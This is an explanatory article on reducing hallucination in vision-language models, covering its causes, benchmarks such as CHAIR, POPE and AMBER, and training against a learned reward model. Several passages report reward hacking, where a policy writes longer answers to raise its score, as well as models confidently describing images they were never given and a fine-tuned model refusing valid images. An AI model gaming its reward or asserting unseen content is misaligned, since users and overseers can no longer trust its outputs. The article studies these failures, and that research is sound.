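# Reinforcement learning and iterative refinement as methods for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

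## Vision-language models and how feedback can change them

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as input along with text. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about a chart or transcribe a receipt. It also fairly often makes claims that the image does not support, such as mentioning an object that isn't there or getting a colour wrong. Researchers call these claims hallucinations. Faithfulness is the degree to which the image supports everything in the answer.

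Developers try to reduce hallucination in two broad ways. They can collect feedback on the model's answers and use it to change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and have the model check and rewrite each answer. Both approaches act on the same process of turning an image into text, so this section explains that process first.

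### From an image to a sentence

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen and ask for a description. The photograph shows a refrigerator, a red kettle on the stove, two chairs, a cat under the table and a woman standing by the stove. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) says that such models usually consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

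The encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each patch. The connector converts these features into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens (words and word fragments) that the language model processes. Some connectors are small networks that convert the features directly. Others use a fixed set of learned queries to extract a smaller number of tokens. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this second method loses fine visual detail.

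The number of visual tokens limits how much image detail reaches the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the original DeepStack model turns a 336-pixel view of the image into 576 visual tokens. These form a 24-by-24 grid, so a small object may have to share a cell with its surroundings. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one token. To preserve visual detail, Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model.

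The language model receives the visual tokens, then the question, and writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. If it writes "microwave" while describing a kitchen, it continues the description as if the kitchen has a microwave.

An unsupported word can enter at any of these stages. The encoder may fail to register the kettle's colour, the connector may distort it, or the language model may receive it intact and still write "blue". Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to distinguish these cases. They used the language model's own output layer to convert the internal state of each visual token, at every layer, into a ranking of vocabulary words. They checked whether the correct word ("yellow", say) ranked above its rivals ("red",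 "blue") inside the region where the object stood. A small classifier, or probe, combined the scores from all layers, and another probe checked whether the model had located the object.

The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of the cases where LLaVA-1.6-7B answered wrongly and 70.0% of those where Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which depend on an assumption about how the probe responds to noise added to the object. Forcing the models to put more attention on the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The probe results therefore have some predictive value, but about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained. The study covers only two models, each with about seven billion parameters, and only questions about colour,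 material and shape.

If the result holds more widely, it is encouraging for training on feedback, which can teach a language model to use information it already receives. Feedback can't restore a detail that the encoder discarded, so at best it can teach the model not to mention that detail.

### Kinds of hallucination

The kitchen photograph allows for at least five sorts of false statement:

- **Object:** "There is a microwave on the counter." The kitchen has none.
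- **Attribute:** "The kettle is blue." It is red.
- **Count:** "Three chairs stand at the table." There are two.
- **Position:** "The cat is lying on the table." It is underneath.
- **Relation:** "The woman is filling the kettle." She is only standing near it.

Authors classify hallucinations differently. Bai and colleagues use three classes (object category, attribute and relation), with counts under attributes and relative positions under relations. Leaving out the cat is a failure of coverage but makes no false claim, so a model can lower its hallucination rate simply by writing less.

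Models can also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models questions about pictures without including the pictures. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call this a mirage rather than a hallucination because the model invents the whole input, not just a detail within it. Both probably occur because a model can get close to a plausible answer from text alone.

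### Why it happens

A language prior is what the model expects from text statistics alone. Bai and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red banana, which a model may describe as yellow because bananas in text are usually yellow. They attribute this to an imbalance between the model's components. The components do differ in size. In Qwen-VL, an early model, Yin and colleagues count 7.7 billion parameters in the language model and 1.9 billion in the encoder. To measure the effect of language priors, Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy.

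*FADE* (2026) offers some evidence on where in the network the prior takes over. It separates the contribution of attention, which draws information from other tokens, from that of the feed-forward blocks, which process each position by itself. Attention pushed towards the correct answer both when the model was right and when it was wrong. The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the correct answer when the model was right and away from it when the model was wrong. This evidence is tentative because the comparison uses 40 right answers and only 10 wrong ones.

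*Revisit What You See* (2025) uses a larger sample of 500 captions. With the visual tokens in place, real objects received more probability on average than hallucinated ones. When the researchers removed those tokens, hallucinated objects received more, so the image does affect which objects the model favors. But at the 190 steps where the model produced a hallucinated word, hallucinated objects received more probability with or without the image. That is partly a selection effect, since these are the steps where the model made an error. It is more notable that removing the image barely changed the gap.

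Models learn a more specific kind of prior from objects that often appear together. Kitchens with refrigerators tend to have microwaves, so a model trained on many images of such kitchens is prone to answer "yes" when a user asks about a microwave that isn't there. Bai and colleagues expect larger datasets to weaken this effect but not remove it, because some combinations of objects will still be rare.

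The training captions are unreliable. Much of the early training data pairs web images with whatever text accompanied them on the page, and Yin and colleagues describe those captions as short and noisy. Later training uses cleaner examples, but for LLaVA, an influential open model, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote many of them without seeing the images. Such datasets also contain few questions whose correct answer is "no". Researchers disagree about how detailed captions should be. Some want richer ones, while others suspect that captions listing details too fine for the encoder teach the model to state what it cannot see.

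Answer length is another factor in hallucination. As an answer grows, more of the model's attention goes to the text it has already written and less to the image. *IKOD* (2025) finds that, across eight models, hallucinated objects appear 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points further into a caption than real ones, with somewhat lower attention to the image when they appear. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports the same association and finds that attention to the image falls steadily as the model writes.

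Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, doubt that length itself causes the hallucinations. They cropped images to about a third of their area, and in a separate test they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer. Their explanation is that the model runs out of things it can recognise and continues the description with things that would fit. When they used five different prompts for each image, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared under just one prompt, so most were not random slips. The three models in the study are old, but if the explanation is right, a model that learned to stop when it had nothing left to report would hallucinate less at any length.

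### What copying good answers leaves out

After its initial training, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect images, questions and good answers, and adjust the weights so that each token of the good answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For the kitchen, the good answer might be "A red kettle sits on the stove." The model never produces its own sentence about a microwave and receives a correction, so this training can weaken the habit of writing "microwave" only indirectly.

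Training also gives models little reward for using the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap in score between the best possible model that ignores the image and the best that uses it equals the information the image adds once the question is known. That gap is small when the question largely determines the answer. In the paper's data from ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Ordinary training data also never include missing or mismatched images, so models are never rewarded for declining to answer.

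Research on text-only models also points to problems with supervised fine-tuning. *TruthRL* (2025) argues that it trains a model to answer every question, even when the model is unsure. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on a mixture of known and unfamiliar facts. Accuracy on other facts that the models had previously got right fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts. They attribute the fall mainly to interference between related facts, and less to a learned habit of guessing. None of these studies tested whether the same happens with visual details.

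Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce hallucination. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B further training on three datasets and measured how often it mentioned absent objects, on a score where lower is better. The model started at 32.0. Plain supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 34.0 on one dataset and lowered it to 30.5 and 29.1 on the other two. The researchers then turned the model's own mistakes into extra training questions. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, they added the question "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No". With these questions added, the scores were 26.5, 26.2 and 25.4, slightly better than the best of three preference-training methods on the same data.

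Ahmed and colleagues learned a similar lesson when they fine-tuned models to decline blank and wrong images, after a preparatory stage that trained the connector to match questions with images. The rate of mirage answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but one of the models also refused between 3.5% and 25% of good images across four training runs. This evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning lacks examples of the model's own errors and of cases where it should decline to answer. Someone has to build those examples, whereas reinforcement learning gets at least the errors without that work because it starts from the model's own answers.

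### The vocabulary of feedback

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. Given the kitchen photograph, the policy might produce four descriptions, two of which mention a microwave. Each description receives a number called a reward. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) distinguishes two sources of reward. One is a reward model, a network that learns from human or AI judgements to score answers. The other is a program that applies a rule, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the policy generates new answers for the next update.

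The reward determines what the model learns. *TruthRL* notes that rewarding only correct answers may fail to prevent hallucination, because it does not reward abstaining. The reward is also coarse, because a reward model usually gives the completed answer a single score. If a hundred-word description contains one false word, the score does not identify it.

Most methods also keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. A drift penalty lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the main reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, if the reward model favours long descriptions, the policy will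 write longer ones, and hallucinations are concentrated in the later parts of long descriptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. However, the reference model also hallucinates, so keeping the policy close to it preserves some of that behaviour.

Feedback often comes as a preference pair, which is two answers to the same image and question with one marked as better. Developers can train a reward model on these pairs or train the policy on them directly, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no pairs and scores each sampled answer against the others for the same question.

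The source of the answers used for training matters. On-policy data consist of answers sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from people or other models. *FINER* (2026) describes one off-policy method, POVID, in which GPT-4V inserts false objects, attributes and relations into the answers marked as worse. Inserted errors are easy to produce and control, but the model being trained may never make them itself, in which case training against them does little to reduce its actual errors.

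### Three loops called refinement

The word "refinement" covers three different procedures in this literature, and they have very different costs.

In ordinary feedback training, feedback marks answers as better or worse, the model's weights are updated, and the cycle repeats many times within a single run. Developers pay for the judgements and the computing. Zhu and colleagues note that DPO has to hold two large models in memory, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, has to hold four. Once training ends, the extra models are no longer needed, and producing an answer of a given length takes as much computing as it did before.

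A developer can also repeat the whole training procedure over several rounds. After each round, the updated model writes new answers and a judge labels them for the next. RLAIF-V, which *FINER* cites as an example, works this way. The extra rounds keep the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current model. Once a model has stopped describing microwaves that aren't in the image, it learns nothing more from old answers containing that mistake. Each round requires more sampling and labelling but adds no computation when the model is used.

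Self-refinement revises a single answer while the weights stay fixed. The model writes a draft, receives a critique and rewrites the draft, once or in several passes. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes a text-only version in which one model comments on individual sentences of an answer and another uses the comments to rewrite it. Even one round takes three generations instead of one, and the user waits for all of them on every question. Because the weights don't change, the model can hallucinate the same object in its draft the next time it is given the same photograph.

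Some systems cost developers more to train and users more to run. REVERSE, also described in *FINER*, trains a model to emit special uncertainty tokens and to revise its own text when they appear. For a heavily used model, training is more economical than revision because its cost is spread over every later answer. Revision by prompting doesn't require access to the weights, so it is often the only option for someone using a commercial model through an interface.

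## Measuring hallucination and faithfulness to the image

Researchers disagree about how to measure hallucination. Some tests count false objects in captions. Others use yes-or-no questions, or have a person or another model grade the answers. Still others remove the image to measure how much the answers depended on it. These tests often give different results, so a claim that a method halves hallucination means little without the name of the test.

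### Counting false objects in captions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) dates from the years before modern vision-language models and is still common. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions of it:

- CHAIRi = false object mentions ÷ all object mentions
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one false object ÷ all captions

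A program splits each caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. For example, it matches "player" to "person", but it must not count "hot dog" as a dog. The program then checks the caption's objects against those that COCO's annotators outlined in the image and those that people mentioned when they captioned it. With only one of these sources, it counted real objects as hallucinations, because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see.

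The same paper gave early evidence that reinforcement learning can increase hallucination. Some developers were using it to raise CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption resembles human captions. For one model, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with a false object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. A simpler model improved slightly on both measures. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalises false objects too lightly. If so, a model could earn a higher reward even while adding more false objects.

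CHAIR checks only whether the kinds of object mentioned in a description are present in the image. In a description of the kitchen photograph, an invented microwave counts as an error because COCO has a microwave category, but a blue kettle, a third chair or a cat on top of the table doesn't. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much this leaves out. Annotators corrected about 1,400 model answers, and only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects. Another 20.3% concerned positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes, and the rest were for actions and miscellaneous errors.

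Object HalBench applies the CHAIR formulas to detailed descriptions and misses the same kinds of errors as CHAIR. Yu and colleagues used eight prompts to make its results more stable, and reported hallucination rates per object mention (CHAIRi) and per response (CHAIRs).

Both rates also depend heavily on the length of the model's output. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". With the second prompt, LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and the share containing a false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 36 to 99 words, and the share rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP produced about eight words with either prompt, and its share stayed below 4%.

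Longer captions are more likely to contain an error partly because they mention more objects. If each mention has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with three mentions has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 40% chance. But the share of LLaVA's object mentions that were false also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, which the number of mentions alone can't explain. The rise fits the finding that false objects tend to appear late in a caption.

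### Coverage and the advantage of saying less

The kitchen photograph contains objects from six COCO categories: person, cat, chair, dining table, refrigerator and oven. Suppose a model's description includes a woman, a stove, a refrigerator, a cat and a microwave. Only the microwave is not in the photograph. After some training, the model's description includes only the woman and the cat.

| Caption | False mentions | Coverage |
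|---|---|---|
| Woman, stove, refrigerator, cat, microwave | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Woman, cat | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Woman, stove, refrigerator, cat | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, but the model now reports half as many of the real objects. The last row shows the same caption without the microwave, which is presumably what a developer would want. CHAIR gives the last two captions the same perfect score.

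Whether the two-object caption is an improvement depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired users of automatic captions preferred coverage and others preferred correctness. Judging captions by hallucination rate alone favours correctness by default.

*AMBER* (2023) introduced a benchmark that measures coverage directly. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), it has 1,004 images in which people labelled the visible objects, their properties, which objects touch each other, and which absent objects a model is likely to imagine. For free descriptions it reports four numbers:

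- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are false
- Cover, the share of real objects that the model mentions
- Hal, which is 1 if the description contains any false object and 0 otherwise
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely inventions

The five-object caption would score 0.20 on CHAIR, 0.67 on Cover and 1 on Hal. If microwaves are on the list for that image, the caption would also score 0.20 on Cog.

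AMBER computes a CHAIR rate for each image and averages the rates, whereas the original metric pools the mentions from all images, so the two scores are not quite comparable. If one caption has one false object out of two and another has one out of ten, AMBER reports 30% and the original formula about 17%. AMBER therefore gives more weight to errors in short captions. Descriptions of Hal also differ. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) says that Hal includes errors in attributes and relations, but the formula in *AMBER* depends only on objects.

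AMBER also has a set of yes-or-no questions and a combined score, ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), where F1 measures performance on those questions. The formula leaves out Cover, so shortening the kitchen caption to the woman and the cat raises the combined score by 0.10 even though it halves coverage. Reporting only the combined score therefore loses the benchmark's main advantage. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* takes a better approach and reports a coverage figure with every hallucination rate, pairing CHAIR with recall and Hal with Cover.

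Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. They compared LLaVA with LRV, a model whose developers tried to reduce hallucination partly by limiting answer length. On Object HalBench, 63.0% of LLaVA's descriptions contained a false object, against 32.3% of LRV's. When people marked every kind of error on a mixed set of prompts, the figures were 80.8% for LLaVA and 82.9% for LRV. LRV also had the lowest informativeness score of the nine models compared. The two models differ in more than answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but Object HalBench alone would have made LRV look much more faithful than LLaVA.

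### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the effects of caption length. The model being tested answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO images, with three present and three absent objects per image. The three versions of POPE differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them from all absent COCO objects, the popular version uses those most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. In the adversarial version, a picture of a kitchen without a refrigerator would get a question about a refrigerator.

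The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 overrates models that say "yes" to everything. Half the correct answers are "yes", so such a model has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. In the original study, mPLUG-Owl said "yes" to 96% of the questions in the random version and had an F1 of 68.1, although its accuracy was only 53.3%. The yes-or-no part of AMBER reduces this problem by computing precision and recall on the questions whose answer is "no". It still computes accuracy on all the questions, so that a model can't do well by always saying "no".

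POPE inherits labeling errors from COCO. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. Of the "no" questions, 1.7% were mislabeled and 4.3% were ambiguous. On POPE's random version, the corrected labels nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models, because the models had made some of the same mistakes as the annotators. The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Many of these models already scored above 90%, so small differences between them would mean little even with correct labels.

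*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also finds many objects missing from COCO's annotations, partly because annotators could mark a crowd with a single label instead of outlining each person. These crowd labels should affect counting questions more than questions about whether a person is present.

Another, more mundane source of error is how researchers read the model's answer. Instead of letting the model write a reply, some evaluation code compares the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" and takes the higher one. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that this can go wrong with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes "Yes" and "No" with a capital letter and a preceding space. These are different tokens, and across 9,000 questions the model never produced the two that the code compares. Its F1 on the adversarial version was 76.1 with that method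 and 82.2 when all spellings were included, although the model and its answers were the same. This difference of 6.1 points is larger than the improvement reported in five of the six papers on reducing hallucination that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six states how the answers were read, so readers can't tell whether the problem affected the results.

Even a perfect version of POPE would not test how accurately a model describes images. A model may correctly answer that an image contains no microwave, yet mention one when describing it. Training on similar questions can also raise the score. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, added yes-or-no questions to LLaVA's fine-tuning data, and its POPE score rose from 76.0 to 82.0. They suggest this may be because the added questions have the same format as POPE's. The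 model's score for open conversation fell from 81.0 to 30.4.

HallusionBench uses yes-or-no questions for harder material. *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models* (2024) describes it as a set of images and questions that experts made by hand to test for language hallucination, where the language prior overrides the picture, and visual illusion, where the model misreads the picture. The questions go beyond whether common objects are present, but the yes-or-no format still lets a model guess, and a correct "no" doesn't show what the model would have written in a description.

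### Judge models and human marking

Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench, which consists of 96 open questions, each with its own image. The questions cover twelve topics and fall into eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and things that aren't in the picture. To make the benchmark difficult, Sun and colleagues kept questions that made a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model hallucinate.

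GPT-4 rates the answers. The version available at the time couldn't process images, so it received the question, the model's answer, a list of the kinds of object in the image and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with human judgements in 94% of cases, based on answers from only two models.

Yu and colleagues had less success with the same benchmark, finding that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because the text describing the images was incomplete. For example, if the reference answer for a picture of a kitchen doesn't mention the clock on the wall, a judge that can't see the picture can't determine whether a clock in the model's answer is real. Yu and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 only to rate informativeness and had people decide which answers contained hallucinations. Giving the judge the image would remove this obstacle, but the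 judge would then be a vision-language model that may hallucinate too.

MMHal-Bench has two other weaknesses. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend using it together with a test of helpfulness. It also has only 96 questions, so a measured hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the benchmark can detect only large differences between methods.

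Human annotation is the most complete of these measures. For MHumanEval, Yu and colleagues combined 50 prompts from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench. Annotators marked every false segment in the answers and classified it as an error about an object, a position, a number or something else. They found hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, the strongest commercial model in the comparison. On Object HalBench, which counts only hallucinated objects, 13.6% of its answers contained any. The prompts are partly different, but much of the gap probably comes from errors that an object count misses.

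Two models can differ widely on one hallucination test and not at all on another. On Object HalBench, the model that Yu and colleagues trained on human corrections hallucinated in 12.2% of its responses, against 46.3% for the open model LLaVA-1.5. When people judged the two models' answers to MMHal-Bench, the rate was 52.1% for both. Both results may be right, since MMHal-Bench consists mostly of short questions and Object HalBench requires long descriptions, but quoting only one would be misleading.

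Human marking is slow and expensive, which is why the samples are small. People also miss errors, particularly in long answers.

### Removing the image

All of these tests compare the model's words with the picture, but none of them shows whether the model used the picture to produce those words. If a model correctly says that the banana in an image is yellow, the statement is faithful even if the image had no influence on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the output alone whether the image had any influence, and therefore compares the answers a model gives with and without the image. This is only a proxy, because identical answers could mean that the model ignored the image or that the image confirmed what the model would have guessed.

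Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University made two measurements of this kind. For the first, they wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any image. When asked "What is the license plate number shown?", Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, and the average mirage rate was over 60%. Judging these replies is easier than judging answers on MMHal-Bench because the judge doesn't need to know what is in a picture.

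The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models detected the missing image more often in consumer chat interfaces than through programming interfaces, but adding a line indicating one attachment largely removed that advantage.

In the second measurement, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The researchers calculated this by dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top.

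These percentages are easy to overinterpret because they include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 48%, compared with 76% with them. Its accuracy without images was therefore 63% of its accuracy with them. The paper describes the questions as having four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still striking because MMMU-Pro was meant to exclude questions that text-only models could solve.

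Some of the remaining accuracy comes from patterns in how people write test questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models they tested, and radiologists by more than ten percent on average.

Accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness because a method that raises accuracy on a visual benchmark may have made the model better at reading images or better at guessing from the question. The seriousness of this problem varies by subject. Across the ten domains covered by *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. A high score is fairly good evidence of image use in domains at the top of that range, but almost worthless as evidence in those at the bottom.

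To clean up existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy test then dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because the remaining questions are ones the model got wrong without the image, and it would score zero if it repeated those answers. The researchers therefore treat the cleaned scores as a way to compare those three models, not as absolute measures.

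Another approach is to measure how much attention the model pays to the image, but this has not worked reliably. Studies of captions found that models paid somewhat less attention to the image when they named an object that wasn't in it. Jayakumar and Thilak found the reverse on 3,000 yes-or-no questions, where LLaVA-1.5-7B paid more attention to the image when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. Attention shows where information could have come from, but the model may still misinterpret or override that information.

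The newest models that Asadi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for later models. Some recent versions had higher mirage rates than their predecessors. Research on reducing hallucination tends to use much older models. All six papers in Jayakumar and Thilak's survey report results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which came out in 2023.

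### Controls for a convincing comparison

A study of a new method should test the same base model before and after applying it, with the same prompts and evaluation code. Taking the "before" score from another paper is risky. In Jayakumar and Thilak's survey, the published adversarial POPE scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 73.5 to 82.1, a wider spread than most of the improvements.

For descriptions, the study should report answer length and coverage along with the hallucination rate. If the rate falls while length and coverage stay about the same, the model has probably stopped making some false statements. If all three fall, the model may just be saying less. The researchers can check this by having the original model write equally short descriptions and comparing the two models' hallucination rates.

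Human raters should also check a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. They should record every type of error, because a method that removes mentions of objects that aren't in the image could still leave wrong colours and positions. The sample has to be large enough to detect the claimed improvement, and 100 answers are often too few.

Researchers should repeat the test without the images, before and after training. Suppose accuracy with images rises from 60% to 66%. If accuracy without them rises from 45% to 51%, the whole gain could come from better guessing. If it stays at 45%, the gain depends on the image. The prompt should not mention that the image is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Such a prompt would make the benchmark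 seem to depend on images more than it does.

This last control can be misleading for models that have learned to decline when the image is blank, because they will score close to zero without images even if they guess as much as before when given one. A better test for these models is to swap in a similar image with a different correct answer and see whether the model's answer changes too.

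## Training against a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy generates, and people can't mark hundreds of thousands of answers while a model trains. Developers can instead ask people to compare a few thousand pairs of answers, train a reward model on those choices, and use it to score the policy's answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were already using to train text models. Sun and colleagues applied it to vision-language models in September 2023 with LLaVA-RLHF.

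### From human comparisons to a reward

A fine-tuned LLaVA model first wrote alternative replies in 10,000 conversations about images. Crowdworkers then compared two replies at a time and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, using helpfulness only to break ties. Given a dull but accurate description of a kitchen and a lively one that adds a microwave not in the image, a worker should pick the dull one. The comparisons cost about $3,000.

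The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned LLaVA. The researchers replaced its output layer with one that turns the features of the last token into a single number, so the score takes in the image, the question and the whole answer. Training minimises this loss:

L = −E[log σ(r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻))]

I is the image, x is the question, y⁺ is the reply that the worker preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The reward model's score is r, and E is the average over all the comparisons. The logistic function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that y⁺ is better. If the accurate description scores one point higher than the one with the microwave, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to the score of every answer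 about one photograph would not change it.

The policy also starts as the fine-tuned model, and its training maximises this objective:

J = E[r(I, x, y) − β · KL(π(y | I, x) ‖ π₀(y | I, x))]

Here π is the policy, y is an answer sampled from it, and π₀ is the frozen reference model. The second term is the drift penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Sun and colleagues set β to 0.1. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write that answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points.

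The researchers used PPO to maximise this objective. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, predicts the score. Training makes the tokens of that answer more probable if the score is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower. PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. The full run made four passes over about 72,000 questions.

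### A reward model with the same blind spots

The reward model had the same trouble understanding images as the policy. If LLaVA can't tell that a kitchen in an image has no microwave, a reward model built from LLaVA may not be able to tell either, and it then won't penalize the policy for mentioning one. In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. The policy could also raise its score by writing longer answers, a form of reward hacking that tended to produce more hallucinations.

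Developers of text models had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues thought this was too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would fix a reward model that couldn't detect the errors. Instead, they used a larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters even when the policy had only seven billion, and gave it extra information. They called this method Factually Augmented RLHF, or Fact-RLHF.

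The extra information was mainly five human-written captions from COCO, which the reward model received along with the image. For some questions it received written explanations of the answer instead. If a response mentions a microwave and none of the captions does, the reward model has some evidence that the microwave is hallucinated. The policy never receives the captions, so they aren't needed after training. Captions are incomplete, however, so a response could also lose points for correctly mentioning something they omit.

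Two rules adjusted the score further. About 22,000 of the training questions had a known yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer, and a correct reply earned two extra points. The other rule divided the number of tokens in the reply by 896, the maximum, and multiplied the result by −10 for general questions and by −40 for detailed descriptions, so a description of 224 tokens lost ten points. For questions that called for complex reasoning, the multiplier was +2.5, which gave longer replies a small advantage.

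### Separating the data from the reinforcement learning

LLaVA-RLHF differs from the original LLaVA in its supervised data and its use of reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues improved the supervised data by adding about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets, including yes-or-no questions and captions. They tested the model at each stage, so their results show how much each change contributed.

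One of the main tests was LLaVA-Bench, on which a text-only GPT-4 rates a model's answers relative to GPT-4's own. Reinforcement learning raised scores on this test more than the better data did. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 81.0 to 86.3 with the better data and to 94.1 after reinforcement learning. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 84.9 to 85.2 and then to 95.6.

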